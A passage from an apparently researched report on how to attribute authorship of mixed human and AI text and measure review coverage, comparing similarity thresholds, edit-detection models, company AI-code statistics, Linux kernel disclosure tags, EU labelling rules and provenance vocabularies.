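The tool can also credit the AI with a person's work, because it matches lines by resemblance. If the AI wrote `limit = rent * 0.1` and a person later types a new line, `floor = rent * 0.1`, the two have a similarity score of 0.78, and the tool counts the person's line as an edited AI line. The AI's version of the file also includes lines that a person wrote earlier and the AI left unchanged. If the person then corrects a word in one of those lines, the tool would apparently count that line as an edited AI line too.

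A comment in whogitit's code describes the 0.6 threshold as a default that users can override, but gives no reason for the number and mentions no test of it against people's judgement. The threshold affects the headline figure, "AI involvement", because whogitit counts edited AI lines towards it. In one of its sample summaries, 145 of 200 added lines are AI, 12 are edited AI and 43 are human, so AI involvement is 78.5%. If the threshold were strict enough to count the 12 edited lines as human, it would be 72.5%. Deleted lines don't affect the figure, so if an AI removed a safety check that a person had written, the summary wouldn't show it.

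EditLens has more evidence behind it than either of these. Thai and colleagues, most of them at the detection company Pangram Labs, trained it to estimate how much an AI has edited a human text when only the edited version is available. AI editing leaves traces that make this possible. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) found, for instance, that "notably" was 27 times as frequent in AI-edited text as in human writing.

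To train EditLens, Thai and colleagues needed examples with known amounts of editing. They had AI models edit human texts from before the release of large language models in 2022, following instructions such as "Make this more formal", and then measured the distance between the two versions. They didn't use Levenshtein distance for this. One of their two measures turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning (an embedding) and calculates how far apart the lists are. A distance of up to 0.03 counted as no AI editing, and 0.15 or more counted as fully AI-generated. In between, the score rises in a straight line:

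Score = (distance − 0.03) ÷ (0.15 − 0.03)

A distance of 0.09 therefore gives a score of 0.5.

The researchers chose the lower cut-off by looking through edits and deciding which ones, such as an added comma, were small enough to leave the text entirely human. For the upper cut-off, they had AI models write complete texts to match the human ones, and picked the distance that best separated these from the most heavily edited human texts. The lower cut-off is therefore the researchers' opinion, and the upper one depends on the prompts and models they used.

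EditLens checked its distance measure against the judgement of three annotators who read a lot of AI text. Each looked at 100 human texts, with two AI-edited versions of each, and said which version contained more AI edits. With the distance measure counted as a fourth annotator, agreement was 0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. It fell to between 0.50 and 0.55 when the researchers sorted the distances into four to six bands, which is closer to what a threshold rule does. The result supports using EditLens to rank texts by the amount of AI editing, but not any particular cut-off, since nobody asked the annotators at what point a text stopped being the human's. Both edited versions were always within 15 words of the original length, so the test didn't cover edits that greatly shorten or expand a text.

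Their other measure detects phrases in the edited text that have no close match in the original, so it does not register deletions. If an AI removed "Do not take with alcohol" from a leaflet, this measure would show no change.

Anyone who uses EditLens to sort texts into classes also needs cut-offs for its scores. In their tests, Thai and colleagues used 0.039 to separate human writing from text with any AI involvement, and 0.960 to separate fully AI-generated text from everything else. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* uses 0.16 and 0.63. A text that scores 0.7 would be AI-edited under the first pair and AI-generated under the second. The two papers used versions of EditLens built on different language models, so their scores may not be directly comparable. Still, a statistic based on EditLens is hard to interpret if the cut-offs aren't reported.

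EditLens scores also usually fall when people edit AI-written texts. When experts did the editing, the score fell in 89% of cases, by 0.33 on average, although the size of the drop varied widely. This fits the idea that editing gradually makes a text less the AI's work, but it doesn't show how large a drop should change who counts as the author.

Any single score also leaves out how the edits are spread. *MixDetect* (Bao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) calculates the amount of AI editing by multiplying scope, the share of words that the AI affected, by intensity, how much it changed those words on average. If an AI lightly rephrases 60% of a text, with an intensity of 0.2, the amount is 0.12. If it completely replaces 12% of the text, the amount is also 0.12. Someone deciding what to reread would treat these texts differently, because the first has mostly minor changes affecting more than half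 of the words, while the second may contain a whole new paragraph.

MixDetect's overall scores rank texts in nearly the same order as EditLens does, with a correlation of 0.91. However, Bao and colleagues trained their model on the EditLens data, which weakens the agreement as confirmation. They derived the correct answer for each word by automatically aligning the two versions of a text rather than by asking people. Deleted words get no score because they are no longer in the text.

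### What a threshold does to coverage

Switching between cut-offs like these can change coverage even if people read the same drafts. Suppose requesters edited 100 AI drafts, changing less than 33% of the text in 70 drafts, between 33% and 50% in 15, and more than 50% in the other 15. Colleagues reviewed 30 of the 70 least-edited drafts and none of the others.

| Rule | AI items | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
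| Every draft remains AI work | 100 | 30% |
| Human once more than 50% has changed | 85 | 35% |
| Human once more than 33% has changed | 70 | 43% |

As with a last-writer rule, an office can raise its figures by making trivial edits, but here only to drafts just below the limit.

Counting each document as AI work in proportion to the AI share of its final text would avoid the sudden jump, because one extra edit would make little difference. A letter that is 67% AI-written would add 0.67 to the denominator, and 0.67 to the numerator if a colleague reviewed it. This is fairer to the housing officer who rewrote nearly everything. But it assumes that the need for a check is proportional to the amount of AI text. If an AI changed 3% of a leaflet, the leaflet would add only 0.03 to the denominator, so skipping its review would barely lower coverage, even if the 3% included the dose.

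### Texts that go through many rounds

Comparing a draft with a final version works best when there was one draft and one round of editing. Suppose people edit an AI draft ten times, changing a random 10% of it each time. Every round is well below a 33% threshold, so a tool that compares each version only with the one before would still list the AI as the author. Yet only about 35% of the original draft would be left at the end (0.9 multiplied by itself ten times).

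Wikipedia has had this problem for much longer than AI has been writing letters, because its articles can go through thousands of revisions. WikiWho, an algorithm that Fabian Flöck and Maribel Acosta designed for it, tracks the origin of every token, in this case a word, number or punctuation mark. For each new revision, it works roughly as follows:

1. It splits the text into paragraphs, sentences and tokens.
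2. It looks for each paragraph, and then each sentence, in the earlier revisions, including ones well before the latest. If it finds a match, the tokens keep the authors they had.
3. It compares the remaining sentences with the previous revision token by token. Tokens that match keep their authors, and new ones belong to whoever saved the revision.

If an AI writes "The dose is 50 mg twice daily" and a nurse corrects "50" to "5", the nurse becomes the author of "5" and the AI remains the author of the other six words. If someone deletes the sentence by mistake and a colleague restores it a week later, each word keeps its original author. Comparing only the last two versions would credit the colleague with the whole sentence.

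With a record like this, a statistician can work out the AI share of a text at any point in its history, without having to choose which two versions to compare. But WikiWho credits each word to its first writer, so it doesn't solve the paraphrase problem that Thai and colleagues describe. If an AI rewords a person's paragraph, the new words count as the AI's. WikiWho also needs every revision. Wikipedia saves them all, but an office where people paste text between a chatbot, an email and a word processor usually won't have them.

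### How Google and Anthropic count

The best-known figures for AI-written code come from companies, and they depend heavily on when the company counts. Chandra and Tabachnyk (2024), in *AI in software engineering at Google*, reported that AI assistance completed 50% of code characters at the company. They define the share as follows:

AI share = accepted AI characters ÷ (accepted AI characters + typed characters)

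The measure leaves out text that engineers copy and paste. It counts AI text when an engineer accepts it, and Chandra and Tabachnyk don't say whether later edits or deletions change the count. The count appears to stay the same. If an engineer accepts 100 characters, deletes 60 and types 20, the formula gives 100 ÷ 120, or 83%, although AI wrote only 67% of the remaining text. An engineer who accepts a 100-character suggestion, deletes all of it and types 100 characters instead still gets 50%.

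The difference may be considerable, given that more than half of the suggestions in GitHub's study had changed within ten minutes. Google's logs include detailed records of edits, according to the same post, so the company could presumably calculate how much accepted text survives. Counting at acceptance is a reasonable way to judge whether engineers find the tool useful, which was the purpose of the post. The resulting count is a poor denominator for review coverage, however, because it includes text that no longer exists.

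Anthropic counts lines later, when code is merged. It claims that Claude wrote more than 80% of its merged code. According to a footnote, this figure is the share of lines "merged to production" that the company can attribute to Claude, so lines that an engineer deleted before the merge don't count. Company leaders have given a higher estimate, of 90% or more, because they include scripts and experimental code that never reach production, according to the same footnote.

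Anthropic calls its figure conservative because its attribution system misses some of Claude's code, and because the lines not attributed to Claude include automatically generated code that no person typed. Both reasons suggest that people typed less than the remaining 20%. But Anthropic doesn't say in the footnote how it classifies a line that Claude wrote and an engineer then changed, or one that an engineer wrote and Claude changed. Suppose that Claude first wrote 80 of every 100 merged lines and engineers later changed something in 20 of those. Claude's share would be 80% if each line were credited to whoever first wrote it, but 60% if it were credited to whoever last changed it.

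Google's 50% and Anthropic's 80% are therefore hard to compare, even apart from the two years between them. Google's figure is a share of characters when they were accepted, while Anthropic's is a share of lines when they were merged. Neither company has said how much of the AI's text a person had changed before it went into use.

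## The view that the responsible person is the author

On this view, the author of a work is the person who answers for it, which means explaining it, correcting it and facing the consequences if it is wrong. For many purposes, it doesn't matter how much of the text that person changed. If a housing officer sends a tenant a letter promising a new boiler by Friday, the tenant will hold the housing office to the promise, whether the officer typed it or accepted it from a chatbot. The officer can't excuse a false promise by pointing out that AI wrote most of the letter. Officials have long signed letters that human assistants drafted for them. An AI system can produce an explanation or a correction, but nobody can sue or discipline it.

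This approach avoids most of the problems with logs and thresholds. Nobody has to record keystrokes or choose between a 33% and a 50% cut-off. Changing one character in every line doesn't change the author, because the same person answers for the letter before and after. It also doesn't matter whether the AI or the officer wrote the first draft.

Holding one person responsible may also improve the checking. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites experiments from 1996 in which people who felt accountable for their decisions put more effort into verifying them and relied less blindly on automation. An officer who could blame the AI for half of a letter might read that half less carefully.

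Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still leads development of its kernel (the core of the operating system), argued along these lines in October 2026. When a colleague asked for rules on disclosing AI use, Torvalds sarcastically proposed banning compilers. These programs turn what programmers write into the instructions a processor runs, yet nobody lists them as authors. "I expect people to understand what they are doing," Torvalds wrote, as quoted in Linuxstans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains*.

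The comparison between AI and compilers is weaker than it looks. Programmers can usually leave a compiler's output unread because compilers are built to preserve the meaning of the code and nearly always do. An AI that gets a one-line request has to make many choices the requester never mentioned, and someone has to read the result to find out what it chose.

### Who signs for code

Open-source projects accept code from strangers, so they need to know whom to ask when something breaks. Fedora, a Linux-based operating system, has the plainest rule: "The contributor is always the author and is fully accountable" (quoted in Attested Delivery's *Recording AI Authorship in Provenance*).

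The Apache Software Foundation, which oversees many open-source projects, has a more qualified version of this view in an unofficial draft, *"Authored by" and "Co-authored" tags*. The tags are lines at the end of a commit message that name the people involved. Under the draft, "authored-by" names the person who made the "substantive creative choices", even if an AI drafted some of the code and the person selected, edited and reviewed it. Apache's test depends on what the person did, while Fedora's covers anyone who contributes. If a programmer submits an agent's code without reading it, the programmer is the author under Fedora's rule, but it isn't clear that the code has an author under Apache's wording.

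Apache's "co-authored-by" tag is harder to use in statistics. The draft recommends it for other people who contributed meaningfully, such as by reviewing the code. It also accepts that some projects use the tag for AI tools, to record provenance, not to make a legal claim. The tag could therefore name a colleague who wrote half the code, a colleague who only reviewed it, or Claude. A statistician who treats every co-author as a writer would throw out some independent reviews. The draft mentions a proposed "ai-assisted-by" tag that would at least separate the AI from the people.

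The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* states that "AI agents MUST NOT add Signed-off-by tags." A person adds that tag to certify the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short statement that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence. Whoever submits AI-generated code must review all of it, make sure it complies with the licence, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility. Even when an AI assistant has found a bug and written the fix, it must leave the result for a person to review and never send anything itself.

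People can sign off on code that someone else wrote, and maintainers add their own sign-offs to patches (sets of changes) that they pass on, so a sign-off isn't quite a claim of authorship. The kernel's rule establishes who is responsible for a patch, but not who wrote it. Fedora also calls the responsible person the author.

Torvalds's own work shows how treating the responsible person as the author can hide an AI's contribution. In October 2026, patches that let the kernel read cached files faster appeared in his repository. He said that he had directed Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, in producing the code, the test programs, the review and the first draft of the description. If Torvalds signs the patches, other developers know whom to ask about them. But a statistician who recorded them as "human-written, signed off" would omit that an AI had written the code and helped review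 it.

### Copyright and the EU's labelling rules

Apache's draft justifies naming a person as the author by citing *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, in which a US appeals court held in March 2025 that only people can be authors under copyright law. The decision supports the view only in ruling out the AI as an author. It doesn't make whoever signs a text the author of every word in it.

The US Copyright Office's registration guidance conflicts with this view. As quoted in LPAR's blog post *Corporate Linux* (2026), the guidance says that people who used AI may claim copyright in "their own contributions". Someone who puts AI-generated text into a longer work should claim only the parts that a person wrote. Someone who creatively arranges human and AI material can claim the selection and arrangement, and should describe what the AI generated.

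The officer who sends an AI's letter unchanged is therefore responsible for the whole letter, though she probably doesn't own the copyright in any of it. To register a mixed work, she would need a record of which passages she wrote, and the accountability view was supposed to make that record unnecessary.

EU law comes closer to the view. Article 50 of the AI Act contains two duties that matter here. Companies that provide generative AI have to mark its output in a way that software can detect, and organisations that use AI to write texts informing the public on matters of public interest have to disclose it. There is an exemption from each:

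| Duty | Who has it | Exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Mark AI output so that software can detect it | The AI's provider | The AI only assists with standard editing, or doesn't substantially alter the user's input or its meaning |
| Disclose that an AI generated or manipulated a public-interest text | The organisation using the AI | The text went through human review or editorial control, and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it |

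The first exemption brings back a threshold, though without a number. The Linux kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* have a similar one. They apply when people in the sign-off chain did not write a "meaningful amount" of a contribution, and they exempt spelling and grammar fixes, reformatting and renaming variables. Such exemptions are sensible, because otherwise nearly everything would need a label. But a proofreading tool can also change a dose in the text, and the person using it would only find out by comparing the two versions.

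The second exemption puts the accountability view into law. A newspaper can publish an AI-written article about an election without an AI label if it checks the article and takes editorial responsibility for it. The law requires review or editorial control, though, as well as responsibility. A company can hold that responsibility, so a publisher's use of the exemption doesn't show which person, if any, read the article closely.

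The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). The Commission published the final code on 10 June. Following the code is voluntary, but the law firm Jones Day expects it to become an important reference point for showing compliance (*European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice*, 2026). The Commission left the exemptions to be clarified in separate guidelines.

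Labels under the second duty would give a misleading denominator for review coverage. Suppose a publisher puts out 100 AI-written articles on public affairs, reviews 80 of them and takes editorial responsibility for those. If it labels only what it has to, it labels the 20 articles that nobody reviewed. A researcher who treated the labelled articles as all the AI-written articles would report coverage of 0%, when the true figure is 80%.

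The marks that AI providers add are a better basis, since a later review doesn't remove the provider's duty to add them. But they would be of little use for source code, which the law firm Reed Smith lists among the exclusions from the marking duty, along with translations and short outputs.

### Answering for work that nobody understands

In their October 2026 paper, Bodkin and colleagues apply the accountability rule to AI research. They hold whoever directed a piece of work and accepted its results accountable for all of it, regardless of how much the AI did. They define the unit, a "contribution", by its purpose and effect. It could be a finished experiment or a change to how a company trains its models, and it may involve hundreds of commits or hundreds of agents running at once. Dividing such a project line by line wouldn't show who decided its purpose.

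They don't treat accountability as evidence that anyone has checked the work. They write that approving AI-written output without comprehension "is meaningless". They quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who says of his own work, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore", and their data from open-source AI projects also suggest that human review is declining. Someone who works like this would still be accountable for the code, and a statistic based on signatures would not reflect how little of it they had read.

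Their remedy is a comprehension audit, which works roughly as follows:

1. Independent auditors choose an important contribution and study it.
2. They meet the people responsible, who have to explain it without help from an AI, much as a doctoral student defends a thesis.
3. The auditors grade the answers. They expect a thorough understanding of the design and of how the code behaves, and good familiarity with the results. Nobody has to explain the inner workings of an AI model better than the rest of the industry can.
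4. If the grade is too low, the team stops developing the contribution, and the company holds back any release that depends on it, until the team has put the problem right. After repeated failures, the unit responsible loses its authorisation to release and has to withdraw affected releases.

No single person needs to know everything, as long as someone on the team understands each key aspect.

An audit that bars AI help is stricter than Torvalds's demand that people understand their code. He recently used AI tools to understand a reported bug in kernel code too obscure for him to follow. A test program then confirmed the bug and found three more, all dating back to 2013. In an audit, he would have to explain the fixes from his own knowledge.

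Under the accountability view, audits would measure the share of sampled contributions that the responsible people could explain, without anyone having to decide which lines the AI wrote. But this statistic would reflect what a team understands on the day of the audit meeting. A team that accepted an agent's work unread could study it after the auditors got in touch, and would then pass without having checked the work before using it.

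### What happens to review coverage

The accountability view has a serious problem as a basis for review coverage. The made-up team from the start of this report has 40 AI documents and 20 edited AI drafts. If a named person signs each of the 60, and signing makes that person the author, the team has produced no AI work. Its review coverage is then 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined. The manager could truthfully report that the team released no unreviewed AI documents, even if nobody had read any of them.

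If one more document goes out automatically without a signature, it becomes the only item counted as AI work, and coverage is 0% or 100% depending on whether someone read it. In the Linux kernel, where every patch needs a sign-off, coverage would always be undefined because no patch would count as AI work.

Supporters of the view can reasonably reply that a signature shows who answers for the work, and a separate disclosure tag can show that an AI helped. The 60 documents would each have both, so all of them would count in the denominator again. Coverage would again be 33%, or 67% if the requesters' edits count as reviews, and nobody would have to call the AI an author to get these figures.

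From version 7.0, the Linux kernel documentation asked contributors to add an "Assisted-by" tag with the name of the AI tool and the version of the model. A later version shortened the tag to "Assisted-by: LLM" and explained that attribution helps to track AI's changing role in development. A statistician would want attribution for a similar reason.

LWN, a Linux news site, counted 18,533 patches in the development of kernel version 7.3 up to its seventh test release, and 1,884 of them, about 10%, had the tag. LWN thinks the real share of AI-assisted patches is much higher. Dave Airlie, who maintains the kernel's graphics code, guessed that roughly 90% of contributors now use large language models. The two percentages don't show how many tags are missing, because Airlie's is a share of people, including those who use AI for only one patch in ten.

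The number was low partly because some contributors had never read the rule and others kept quiet for fear of a backlash. In addition, at least one maintainer removed contributors' tags before applying patches, as Corbet (2026) noted in a proposed change to the documentation. In a reply on the kernel mailing list, a developer described doing this automatically for the networking code, to keep its history free of what they saw as advertising for AI companies. The 10% is therefore lower than the share of patches whose authors disclosed AI help.

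If tags went missing at random, coverage among the tagged patches would still be a fair estimate for the rest. The developer who stripped them thought the opposite was true, and that inexperienced people who simply trust the AI's output were the least likely to add a tag, out of shame or because they wanted full credit. The tag may also change how people review. In an email exchange that Layton (2026) quotes, the senior maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman wanted it as a signal to guide his reviewing. If tagged patches come from more careful people and also get more attention, the coverage figure will be too high. Here is a made-up example:

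| AI-assisted patches | Number | Reviewed | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged | 200 | 180 | 90% |
| Untagged | 800 | 320 | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 500 | 50% |

Someone who can only see the tags would report 90%.

In October 2026 the kernel's leading maintainers agreed at their annual summit to drop the tag. The change had not yet taken effect when Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* reported it, but the current page on AI assistants no longer mentions the tag. Maintainers still want to know how contributors made a patch. According to LWN's account, which LPAR quotes, attendees suggested putting this in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches, instead of in the changelog. That may serve a reviewer who is reading the email anyway, but anyone counting AI-assisted patches would have to go back through the emails and match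 them to the code.

Laurent Pinchart, whose objection prompted Torvalds's remark about compilers, argued that a rule tells people what the project expects and is worth having even if some ignore it. He may be right about its effect on behaviour, since contributors who know their colleagues expect disclosure may take more care. But a count is reliable only if most people comply or there is a good estimate of how many don't, and the kernel had neither.

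Software could add the tags instead. Konstantin Ryabitsev, replying to Corbet's proposal, wrote that he had found it easy to teach an agent to add a line such as "Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]", which also shows what kind of help the AI gave. People would then not have to remember to add the tag, though they could still delete it. Automatic tags can also be wrong, and a bug in one code editor has already credited Copilot with completions it didn't produce. If the tag covers a whole patch, one character changed by an AI could be enough to trigger it, as under the rule that counts any AI part.

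## The view that contributions and checks should be recorded separately

When a tenant asks who wrote a letter, they may want to know who chose the words, who decided what to offer, who is responsible for it, or whether anyone checked it. For mixed work, these questions often have different answers. A housing officer may decide on a new repair date, let an AI write the letter, and sign it without reading the final version. Labelling the letter "human" would be accurate for the decision and the signature but not the wording, and it would not show that nobody checked the final version.

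On the fourth view, an organisation should record each act, such as drafting, editing or reading, and who or what did it, without having to pick one answer about authorship. It should keep the checks separate from the contributions. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (Xexéo, 2026) argues for this explicitly. The origin of a text is poor evidence of whether anyone checked it, because an AI-generated section may have had a careful review, while one that a person wrote may contain errors that nobody looked for.

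The main advantage of separate records over a full log of edits is that they also cover checks. If a colleague reads a letter and changes nothing, the log has no entry for her. If the organisation records her reading too, a statistician can later recalculate review coverage under a different rule, recounting both the AI items and the reviewed items. An organisation that stored only "AI, reviewed" can't find out later whether the reviewer was the requester, or whether the AI changed the text again after the review.

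*ARISMA* (2026), a set of guidelines for systematic reviews, already calls for this separation. Systematic reviews collect and compare the existing studies on a question. Under the guidelines, researchers extracting data from those studies record which fields an AI filled in, which ones people entered, and which ones someone confirmed against the source, so entering a field doesn't count as confirming it.

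### PROV and CRediT

A general format for such records has existed since 2013, when W3C, which sets standards for the web, published PROV. The main document, W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013), sets out a data model with three basic types:

- An entity is a thing, such as one version of a letter.
- An activity happens over a period of time and acts on or with entities. Editing and reading are examples.
- An agent bears responsibility for an activity or for the existence of an entity.

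PROV connects these with a small set of relations. Dublin Core, an organisation that maintains vocabularies for describing documents, lists derivation, usage, generation, attribution and delegation among them. Here is how PROV could describe an AI's revision of a letter and a colleague's reading of it, in slightly simplified notation:

```
version3   wasDerivedFrom      version2
version3   wasGeneratedBy      revising
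revising   used                version2
revising   wasAssociatedWith   AI
AI         actedOnBehalfOf     housing_officer
reading    used                version3
reading    wasAssociatedWith   colleague
```

The fifth line records that the AI was working for the officer, so she can be responsible without getting credit for the AI's wording. The last two lines record a reading that produced no new version, which an edit history would not show.

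However, *LLMography* (2026) points out that PROV has no set way to represent prompts, corrections, rejected suggestions or human validation. One office might count correcting a comma as "review", while another might count only reading the whole text. Their review totals wouldn't be comparable, even if both offices used PROV correctly.

CRediT is a fixed vocabulary of 14 roles that many journals use to describe what each researcher did for a paper. It became an American national standard in 2022, according to NISO's *Contributor Role Taxonomy (CRediT)*. Two of the roles concern writing. "Writing – original draft" is for preparing the first draft, and "Writing – review & editing" covers "critical review, commentary or revision", according to NISO's *CRediT role descriptors*.

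That second role is a bad fit for oversight statistics. Someone who rewrote half the paper and someone who only read it and commented would have the same role, so a statistician couldn't separate the writers from the checkers. The role is also limited to the original research group, which excludes outside reviewers. The separate "validation" role covers whether the results can be reproduced, not whether anyone read the text. CRediT was also designed for people, and it doesn't record the order of their work or the versions they worked on.

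### A label with six facets

Xexéo, a computer scientist at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, proposes a vocabulary for AI-assisted writing in particular. It has six facets, each with its own scale:

| Facet | Levels |
|---|---|
| Form: changes to an existing text | F0 none; F1 spelling and punctuation; F2 grammar; F3 local style; F4 overall structure |
| Generation: how the text came about | G0 a person wrote it; G1 AI completed phrases; G2 simple prompt; G3 detailed prompt; G4 conversation with the AI; G5 multi-step pipeline |
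| Evaluation: who or what reviewed it | E0 nobody; E1 software only; E2 a person, in part; E3 a person, in full; E4 several stages or independent validation |
| Intent: why the person used AI | I0 no AI intent, or unspecified; I1 language correction; I2 transforming existing text; I3 new text; I4 concepts and argument |
| Control: who directed the work | C0 the person; C1 the person, with AI in a narrow task; C2 the person, guiding the AI; C3 mostly the AI, with human selection or approval; C4 a largely autonomous pipeline |
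| Traceability: what records exist | T0 none; T1 informal notes; T2 prompts or excerpts; T3 full logs, model names and drafts; T4 independently verifiable records |

An author can label a whole document, a section or a single paragraph. The first three facets form a core for everyday use, and the other three are for cases that need more detail. The core allows 150 labels, and all six together allow 18,750.

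Xexéo labels his own article F4 G4 E3 I4 C2 T3. An AI drafted successive versions in a long conversation, restructured the article and helped develop its concepts. He set the goals, rejected formulations he found inadequate and corrected misunderstandings, including one in which "conversationality" had become "conservation". He chose E3 rather than E4 because no independent reviewer had reviewed the article yet.

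Even this label is open to dispute. Xexéo rates the article T2 in an earlier example and T3 in the final one. He also rates it E3, which he defines as human review of the entire text, but justifies that rating by saying that he reviewed the conceptual structure and main claims. That sounds closer to E2, which covers review of "selected parts or selected aspects". If the scheme's inventor has trouble applying the levels consistently, others probably will too. He asks researchers to test whether different annotators would choose the same levels, but hasn't run such a test himself.

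Giving evaluation its own scale is a clear improvement on "AI-generated" or "AI-assisted", since a statistician could count the AI-generated texts at each level of review. But E3 doesn't show whether the reviewer was the requester or a colleague, and E4 could mean an independent check or several rounds of review. The label also doesn't record the order of the steps, so a report that a colleague read in full before an AI restructured it can get the same F4 and E3 as one the colleague read after the restructuring.

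### When ideas and wording have different origins

The intent facet is there partly because an AI can shape a text without writing any of it. A person can also shape a text that an AI writes. In August 2026, Pangram's AI detector classified a *Wall Street Journal* opinion piece by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller as entirely AI-generated. He replied that of course he had used AI, and the editor of the opinion pages defended the piece by saying the argument was Druckenmiller's own. *IDEALENS* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the editor offered no evidence from the writing process, such as chat logs. A record of who proposed the argument would have been more useful here than any measure of the wording.

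Zou, Ansari and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough*, measured how far the two origins can diverge. They built a dataset called InsightTrace from 4,057 scientific papers and 12,660 reviews of those papers. Most of the reviews date from 2017 to 2021, before AI writing tools were widespread, so people almost certainly wrote them. The researchers then had three AI models produce new reviews in three ways:

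1. The AI paraphrased a person's review.
2. The AI received the paper and three to five criticisms copied word for word from a person's review, and expanded them into a full review.
3. The AI wrote a review from the paper alone.

The ideas in the third kind count as the AI's. For the other two kinds, GPT-4o compared each sentence with the human material the AI had been given. It labelled the point of the sentence human if it followed fully from that material, hybrid if it followed partly, and AI if it didn't follow at all.

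| AI model and task | Human ideas | Hybrid | AI ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, paraphrasing | 90.6% | 2.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-4o, expanding | 26.8% | 68.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini, paraphrasing | 82.2% | 5.1% | 8.8% |
| Gemini, expanding | 22.5% | 70.1% | 3.1% |
| DeepSeek, paraphrasing | 84.2% | 6.9% | 7.1% |
| DeepSeek, expanding | 6.8% | 86.0% | 4.8% |

An AI produced the wording in all six rows, so a last-writer rule would class every sentence as AI work, yet the share of sentences with fully human ideas ranges from about 7% to 91%. The exact percentages may be inaccurate, because a language model assigned the labels and Zou and colleagues report no human check. In their training data, only 57 of the 50,000 sentences that GPT-4o paraphrased (0.1%) are labelled as AI, and they don't explain why this is so far below the 5.5% in the table.

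They also used GPT-4o to judge where the ideas came from. About 83% of the AI's ideas were either generic to the field or already stated in the paper, compared with 40% of the human ideas. People drew on outside knowledge, such as earlier research, in 28% of their ideas, and the AI did so in under 3%.

The origin of an idea is hard to recover from the finished sentence. The detector that Zou and colleagues built scored about 94 out of 100 on reviews involving GPT-4o, measured by F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms. After they rewrote the AI-worded sentences to remove clues in the style and phrasing, the score fell to 67. Even that score may be too high, because they left the sentences from the original human reviews, a quarter of the test, unchanged, and the detector could still have recognised those by their style.

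InsightTrace has no AI drafts that people edited, so it doesn't cover cases like the housing officer's. The researchers left such drafts out because experts might edit differently if they knew someone would examine their edits, and because conferences rarely have records of how reviewers used AI.

Rajendhran and colleagues tested something close to the missing case. Their detector, IdeaLens, classifies a document from an outline rather than the full text. Each item in the outline gives the role of a passage, such as "evidence" or "recommendation", and briefly describes its content. They trained IdeaLens on paraphrased outlines of a million web documents. They took the labels from Pangram's detector, which classifies text by its wording, so they assumed that whoever wrote a document had also thought of its ideas. They left out documents that Pangram labelled as mixed. As a control, they trained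 a second detector on the full text of the same documents, with the same labels.

In the IdeaShift experiment, AI models wrote documents from prompts that contained more and more of a person's plan. When the prompt gave only the topic, IdeaLens classed 94.9% of the documents as having AI ideas. With a person's full outline, the figure fell to 6.8%, although an AI had still written every word. Pangram's detector flagged 92.4% of those documents. When the plans came from AI-written documents instead, IdeaLens flagged more than 96% at every level of detail, so longer prompts alone don't explain the drop.

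For the reverse case, 17 computer science students and academics wrote 50 stories from outlines of AI-generated stories, without seeing the AI's text. IdeaLens attributed the ideas to AI in 68% of the 50 stories, compared with 8% for Pangram's detector and none for the control. Most of the stories IdeaLens missed had fantasy or speculative elements, and their writers had often added events or details of their own. The 68% is a rough estimate because there were only 50 stories (95% confidence interval 54% to 79%).

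The two studies make a good case for recording the origin of ideas separately. If an AI polishes a person's judgement, a checker mainly has to make sure that the meaning hasn't changed. If a person rewrites an AI's judgement in their own words, the judgement itself still needs checking, even though a typing log would show only human text. But such records will sometimes be vague. Rajendhran and colleagues acknowledge that when people and AI keep revising each other's ideas, it isn't clear how finely to divide the credit.

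### One letter, act by act

Suppose an AI drafts a letter about a late repair, the housing officer edits it, the AI revises it again, and a colleague reads it before it goes out. A record of the acts could look like this:

| Order | Who | Act | Worked on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Housing officer (requester) | Decides on a new repair date and asks for a letter | The tenant's complaint | Request |
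| 2 | AI | Writes 20 sentences | Request | Version 1 |
| 3 | Housing officer | Rewrites 6 sentences, including one that promised a new boiler | Version 1 | Version 2 |
| 4 | AI | Rewords 5 sentences to sound warmer, including 2 of the officer's | Version 2 | Version 3 |
| 5 | Colleague | Reads the whole letter and changes nothing | Version 3 | Approval of version 3 |

The office sends the tenant version 3. The AI made its last change in step 4, and the colleague made the last human check, on version 3, in step 5. The colleague had not requested, written or edited the letter, so this was an independent review.

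A statistician can apply any of the earlier rules to this record. The AI counts as the author of all 20 sentences under a first-writer rule and of 16 under a last-writer rule, because 4 of the officer's sentences remain in the final letter. With a 50% threshold for the AI's share of the final text, the letter counts as AI work. Under a rule that treats the responsible person as the author, it counts as the officer's. The choice of rule doesn't change the record of the colleague's check.

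Suppose steps 4 and 5 had happened in the opposite order. A list of contributors would look the same, but the colleague would have approved version 2 before the AI reworded 5 of the 20 sentences. If the AI then put the promise about the boiler back in, the record would show no human check of it.

Times alone can't rule this out. The colleague might read the letter after step 4 but open an old attachment containing version 2. Her check would come last, yet she would not have seen the AI's final changes. The record therefore has to identify the version she read, so that someone can compare it with the version that was sent. The record also has no entry showing that the officer read version 3 before sending it. She may have read it, but a statistician shouldn't assume that she did.

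Researchers have started to publish similar accounts of their own papers. According to the declaration in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026), the first author approved a plan, an AI then drafted the manuscript (partly from an earlier version that the second author had revised), and finally the authors "reviewed and revised" it. The last step combines a check with more editing, and the declaration doesn't specify whether both authors read the final text. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) tracks versions more closely. Its fourth public version includes a registry of how the author and two AI models produced the text, and the author's later records identify which draft the newer changes apply to.

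### Labour, self-reports and the headline figure

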